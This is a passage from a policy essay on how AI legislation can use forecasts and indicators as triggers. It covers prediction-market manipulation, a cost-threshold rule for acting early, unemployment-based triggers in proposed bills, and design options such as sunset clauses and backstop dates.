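Taking the number from a prediction market would remove the pressure on officials, but a developer could trade to move the price. To push it from 52 cents to 49, the developer might have to sell a million contracts at an average of 50.5 cents. If each contract is worth 52 cents, the expected loss is $15,000. Other traders might have to be outsold too, since they would buy at the lower price and push it back up, but even a loss a hundred times larger would be $1.5 million, less than 1% of the saving. Employees who had seen unpublished test results could also profit by trading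 on them.

A gradual rule, with no single cutoff, would reduce the reward for small distortions of the forecast. If the state inspected a share of new systems equal to the forecast probability, moving the forecast from 52% to 49% would save developers about 3% of the full $200 million cost, or $6 million, instead of all of it. They would still have a reason to lobby.

The rule can also change the likelihood of the event being forecast. Suppose the Linden milestone has a 60% chance without inspections and a 30% chance with them, because inspections slow developers down. The Office then cannot publish an accurate number. If it publishes 60%, Part 3 takes effect and the true chance falls to 30%. If it publishes 30%, Part 3 does not take effect and the true chance is 60%.

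If inspections made developers hurry, the Office would have the opposite problem. If the chance were 40% without the rule and 60% with it, publishing either forecast would make it correct. The Office could publish whichever it preferred and support it with an honest calculation.

A law can solve this by requiring a forecast of what would happen if the rule did not take effect. The deficit law worked roughly this way, since officials projected what the deficit would be without automatic cuts. Sarma and colleagues make the related recommendation that forecasters estimate how outcomes would change under different policies, because a probability alone does not show whether acting would help. With a forecast that assumes no rule, though, nobody finds out whether it was right once the rule takes effect. An office that always exaggerated the danger could credit the rule each time the danger failed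 to appear.

### What carries over to AI

The older laws support three precautions. A forecaster should not work for anyone who stands to gain from the forecast. Sarma and colleagues likewise want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which would exclude AI companies' own estimates. A statute should also explicitly require the most accurate prediction, so that a court has a standard to enforce, and require a correction once the real figure is known.

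Independent forecasting will be harder to arrange for AI, because the best evidence about AI progress belongs to a few companies, whereas Medicare's actuary worked from the government's own payment records. The companies' mixed incentives could help, because a developer that tells investors its systems will soon do most office work cannot easily tell the Technology Office that they won't. If the two statements conflict, an office with access to both could at least ask the company which one it believes.

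The bigger difference is that deficits and fuel output are measured in dollars and gallons, and both sides accepted the final figures even when they disagreed about the projections. Critics could therefore show that the deficit targets had failed, and refiners could show that the EPA had been too optimistic three years in a row. With AI milestones, people often disagree about whether the event has happened at all, and developers and evaluators keep changing the tests.

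Because the biofuel forecasts were made every year, repeated errors in the same direction were evidence of bias, whereas a single error might have been bad luck. Forecasts of next year's training compute, or of the best score on a fixed edition of a test, could build up a similar record, unlike forecasts of AGI's first arrival, which can happen only once. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap on the chance of an AI takeover would be even harder to check, because assessors who estimated the risk at 1% a month and assessors who estimated it at 0.1% would most likely both see no takeover for years.

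## When to act if forecasts may be wrong

Lawmakers usually have to decide before anyone can check a forecast of a distant milestone. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient with a sore throat may or may not have a bacterial infection. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes one answer, the threshold model, in which the doctor should prescribe antibiotics once infection is likely enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm. She doesn't have to think infection is more likely than not.

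### A rule for acting early

The same reasoning works for a law. Suppose a measure takes L years to prepare, and p is the probability that the milestone comes within that time. Let E be the cost of acting if the milestone doesn't come, and H the harm of not having acted if it does. The expected costs are

Acting: (1 − p) × E

Not acting: p × H

Acting is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × E, which rearranges to

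p > E / (E + H)

If E is 1 and H is 9, the state should act when the probability is above 10%. If H is 19, it should act above 5%. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives an equivalent formula for doctors, 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), which shows more clearly that only the ratio of H to E matters.

H should include only the harm that starting now would prevent. For example, if inspectors need two years of training and the milestone comes next month, training them now would prevent little harm. A measure that is already too late therefore has a small H, even if the milestone is very harmful.

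A median date is the wrong input for this rule, because 50% is the right threshold only if E and H are equal. The engineer who forecast the Linden milestone had a median of 2029 but gave the milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A colleague with the same median might give only 2%. If a measure takes a year to prepare and the threshold is 10%, only her forecast would justify acting at the start of 2027. The 2016 survey's forecast for proving major theorems had a median of 2066 but a 10% chance by 2026. A government with a 10% threshold and a measure that took ten years to prepare would have been exactly at its threshold in 2016, 50 years before the median date.

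A legislature can usually decide again next year, but the rule treats the choice as now or never. If the measure takes two years, it would be ready for 2029 if started at the beginning of 2027, and for 2030 if started a year later. The delay matters mainly if the milestone comes in 2029, which the engineer gives a 15% chance. The legislature should therefore compare 15% of H with what it would save by waiting, including the value of a better forecast.

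### Whose probability to use

Whether a state acts can depend on which forecasters it believes. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Suppose a state had been considering a three-year programme that would be useful only if AI reached that standard in time. With a threshold of 5%, it would have acted on the experts' forecast but not the superforecasters', and with a threshold of 10% it would have acted on neither. Acting on the superforecasters' forecast would be justified only if H were more than 42 times E, while 11 times would be enough for the experts' forecast.

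AI reached the gold standard in time, which favours the experts by a ratio of 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7. This doesn't prove that either group was miscalibrated, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts somewhat more, but not much more, because the groups were nearly equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions.

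The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on a similar question, with Christiano putting the probability at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested that someone who had given their views equal weight should give Yudkowsky's twice as much weight as Christiano's if Yudkowsky won, but Christiano's only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky's if Christiano won. He added that it would also be reasonable not to change the weights much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

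The state can combine the two groups' forecasts instead of choosing one. If it had weighted them equally in 2022, its probability would have been about 5.5%, just above a 5% threshold for acting. Any weight above 43% on the experts would have led to the same decision.

It should also allow for the chance that a forecast rests on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the state thinks there is a 20% chance that the superforecasters have misunderstood AI progress, and that in this case the true chance of a gold medal is 25%. The overall probability is then

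0.8 × 2.3% + 0.2 × 25% ≈ 6.8%

which is above the 5% threshold. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from the possibility of a mistake.

This correction matters most for very low probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Researchers have found flawed statistics in about one in ten articles in two elite journals, so an error in the safety argument is far more likely than the disaster it rules out.

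When a forecast is near 50%, errors in either direction could roughly cancel out. Doubt about calibration therefore changes the event's estimated probability, p, only when the possible errors are lopsided, and it never changes the threshold for acting. Correcting p also requires a guess about how likely the event is if the forecasters are wrong, and a campaigner could pick whichever guess gave the answer she wanted.

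### Whether being late is really worse

Thresholds of 5% or 10% are based on the assumption that acting too late does much more harm than acting too early. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, they argue, the government will have paid early for evaluators and technical staff who are useful anyway. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly saw experts' move to earlier forecast dates as a reason to plan early as a precaution.

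This argument is weak because it compares the worst result of waiting with the cheapest kind of action. Hiring evaluators costs little, but a premature licensing rule could shut out start-ups, hinder open-source developers and keep hospitals or banks from using AI to defend themselves. It could also discourage companies from trying to build new products, a loss nobody can count. Sarma and colleagues note that people tend to underweight such harms because they are diffuse and delayed.

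A large enough H can also justify almost any measure. If H is 9,999 times E, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and few people could confidently say that the probability of any serious AI danger is lower than that. Counting only the harm that a particular measure would prevent limits this problem somewhat. For a retraining scheme, H would then exclude the harm from an AI takeover, because retraining wouldn't prevent one. A rule that slows defensive tools may even increase some of the risks it is meant to reduce.

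False alarms also damage credibility. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* notes that people still bring up predictions from about a decade ago that radiologists would be obsolete by now. Suppose E is 1 and H is 19, a false alarm makes a legislature 20 percentage points less likely to prepare next time, and there is a 30% chance that the danger comes later. The lost credibility adds 0.2 × 0.3 × 19, or about 1.1, to E, which raises the threshold from 5% to about 10%.

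The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to act early if the action is easy to reverse. A government that hires evaluators can dismiss them within a year, but repealing a licensing rule won't bring back the companies it drove out of business.

### Which evidence each policy should follow

The decision rule helps explain why Sarma and colleagues tie different policies to different evidence. The last column of the table below shows how the rule applies to each kind of policy.

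| Policy | Evidence to follow | In terms of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Dangerous capabilities that evaluators find before release | H is large, so a small probability is enough |
| Innovation | None, since funding should continue whatever the forecast | E is small or even negative, because the research is useful anyway |
| Labour | Job losses, wages and productivity | Payments can wait for evidence, but preparation can't |

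They favour shorter timelines for security because they think being unprepared is much worse than building evaluation capacity too soon. Evaluators would need access to systems that companies haven't released. The innovation advice works well for basic research and training scientists, but less well for a huge data centre, which could be a very expensive mistake if demand for AI grew slowly.

Labour policy involves deciding when to set up a payment system and when to start making payments. Setting up the system takes years and costs relatively little, so a modest probability of mass unemployment justifies starting now. The payments cost far more but can begin quickly once the system exists, so the government can wait for job losses before making them. Sarma and colleagues warn that this gradual approach assumes disruption will unfold over years. If AI automated much office work at once, they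 say, displaced workers might not find comparable jobs soon enough for retraining to help. They also argue that the public will keep supporting AI development only if the government has credibly committed to managing the disruption.

The categories overlap. A system that can hack computers is a security problem and a reason to fund better defences, and it may also put programmers out of work.

### Triggers based on jobs

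Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills explicitly addressing AI's effects on jobs, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. Some later proposals would trigger a response automatically. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would start a government-wide response if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. The national trigger in the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, a Senate bill on unemployment insurance, instead requires the three-month average unemployment rate to be at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest point in the previous year.

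The difference could delay action by months. Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.1% and then rises by 0.2 points a month from the start of a quarter. The insurance bill's trigger would activate on the fourth month's figures. Schatz's trigger, which uses quarterly averages, would activate only after the twelfth month, when unemployment had reached 6.5%. Most of the job losses might have happened by then. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. But the insurance bill's more sensitive trigger would also activate after a mild rise from 3.5% to 4%, which may have nothing to do with AI.

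Neither trigger would detect people who stop looking for work. If five people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and one gives up, the unemployment rate falls from 5% to 4/99, or about 4%. In July 2026, the economy lost 23,000 jobs while unemployment edged down to 4.1%, because 264,000 people had left the workforce, according to official figures cited in a statement from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer (2026). Counting benefit claims instead wouldn't solve the problem, because claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

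Anthropic (2026) also proposes unemployment as the main trigger, with stronger measures at about 10% and still stronger ones above historical peaks. It would also watch wages, workforce participation and labour's share of national income. Some measures would start at once, such as investment accounts for workers, which need years to grow. At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support rules to slow the pace at which companies replace workers. AI developers would therefore be free of such rules until unemployment had more than doubled from its July level.

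Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, has proposed using several indicators to trigger an "AI dividend", a direct payment to the public. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* says the payment would depend on a lasting fall in workforce participation, falling wages in affected industries, *or* fast productivity growth without matching job growth. Suppose each of the three indicators gives a false alarm in 10% of normal years and detects 80% of real disruptions, and their errors are independent. If any one indicator were enough, the payment would be triggered in about 99% of real disruptions, but also in 27% of normal years. If all three were required, false alarms would fall to 0.1% of normal years, but the payment would be triggered in only 51% of real disruptions.

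| Rule | False alarms | Real disruptions detected |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 99% |
| Any two of three | 3% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

Requiring two of the three indicators is better in both respects than relying on one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an ordinary recession would move all three at once. A drafter can also use different rules for starting and stopping. In the insurance bill, one test starts the extra benefits, but they stop only when several conditions are met together, including two months of falling unemployment and a rate below 5.5%. That makes sense if stopping too soon does more harm than paying for a few extra months.

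OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, calls for support that expands when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", but doesn't specify the thresholds. A statute that used the words "AI-driven" would be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide whether AI or a recession had cost each worker her job, and employers could give whichever reason suited them. Laid-off workers need money whatever the cause, and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends ordinary unemployment insurance, which responds to many kinds of shock.

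A response can also grow with the problem instead of taking effect at a single threshold. Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would tax AI companies to pay for public jobs. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, the tax would be the higher of 2% of the value of tokens (the units of text that AI models process) or 3% of AI revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and both rates would rise with unemployment. Even if predictions of mass job losses are wrong, AI companies could earn a great deal, and every $100 billion of taxable revenue would still produce $3 billion in tax. The computer scientist Serena Booth is therefore only partly right when she argues, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, that the tax will raise little if those predictions are wrong.

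### Comparing the designs

Job statistics are hard for an AI company to manipulate, but they don't help with a security rule that must take effect before anyone is hurt. Drafters can choose from several other designs, or combine them.

| Design | Lead time | How companies could game it | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date with a review | Everyone knows the date in advance | Rush products out before the date, or lobby the reviewers | The date is years too early or too late |
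| Event trigger with an expert panel | None, and the panel needs time to rule | Hide or dispute the evidence | The panel finds the milestone late, or never |
| Several indicators together | Short, because statistics arrive late | Misreport any data they supply themselves | Depends on how many indicators must agree |
| Backstop date | Everyone knows the latest possible start | Stall until the date | The rule starts although nobody needs it yet |
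| Expiry unless renewed | No effect on when the rule starts | Lobby against renewal | The rule lapses just before it is needed |
| Mandatory reassessment | The review adds a delay | Lobby the reviewers | The review ends without action |

An event trigger gives more lead time if an earlier event starts the preparations. In the Linden case, the state could hire and train inspectors when an AI system scores 70%, and begin inspections when one scores 90%. The first step is inexpensive enough that the state could accept a false alarm.

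The decision rule can also help choose a backstop date, such as the 2030 limit on Microsoft's research rights in the AGI clause. Suppose an expert panel has a 75% chance of recognising the Linden milestone promptly and otherwise misses it. Under the engineer's forecast, there is a 15% chance that the milestone will have been reached and recognised by the end of 2027, and a 5% chance that it will have been reached but missed. If the trigger has not operated by then, the chance that the panel has missed the milestone is 5/85, or about 6%. By the end of 2028, it is 10/70, or about 14%. With a threshold of 10%, the backstop should therefore fall during 2028, before the engineer's median date.

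An expiry date, or sunset clause, reduces the loss from acting too early. Suppose a mistaken law causes a loss of 0.25 a year and would normally last twelve years, so E is 3. If H is 19, the threshold is 3/22, or about 14%. If the law expires after four years, E falls to 1 and the threshold to 5%. A 20% chance that the law lapses before it is needed would cut H to about 15 and raise the threshold only to about 6%.

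Scholars disagree about how well sunset clauses work. Underhill and Ayres (2022) argue that these clauses affect whether legislators reach a compromise at all. A legislator who doubts an AI forecast might accept a four-year law but not a permanent one. Supporters have also said that temporary laws encourage financial discipline, because Congress sees the cost again at each renewal. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that temporary laws lack the benefits their supporters promise and harm the political process. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her argument convincing for taxes but too broad as a general rule. Temporary laws seem better suited to AI than to most taxes, since legislators will probably know much more by the time they vote on renewal. But each renewal vote also gives rich companies another chance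 to defeat the law.

The usual interval between sunset dates may be too long for AI laws. American states typically set these dates four to twelve years apart, with a review by legislative staff or auditors, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States*. If AI task time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double 13 times in four years. A yearly review would keep up with AI better, and it needn't put the whole law at risk of expiring each time.

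What happens if officials do nothing matters as much as the timing. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) distinguish laws that expire automatically from those whose expiry depends on a vote. Drafters can make a similar choice about what follows a mandatory reassessment, which might otherwise produce only a document. They could write that Part 3 takes effect 60 days after a system scores 90% unless the Commissioner publishes reasons to delay it, so that the inspections start even if the Commissioner does nothing.
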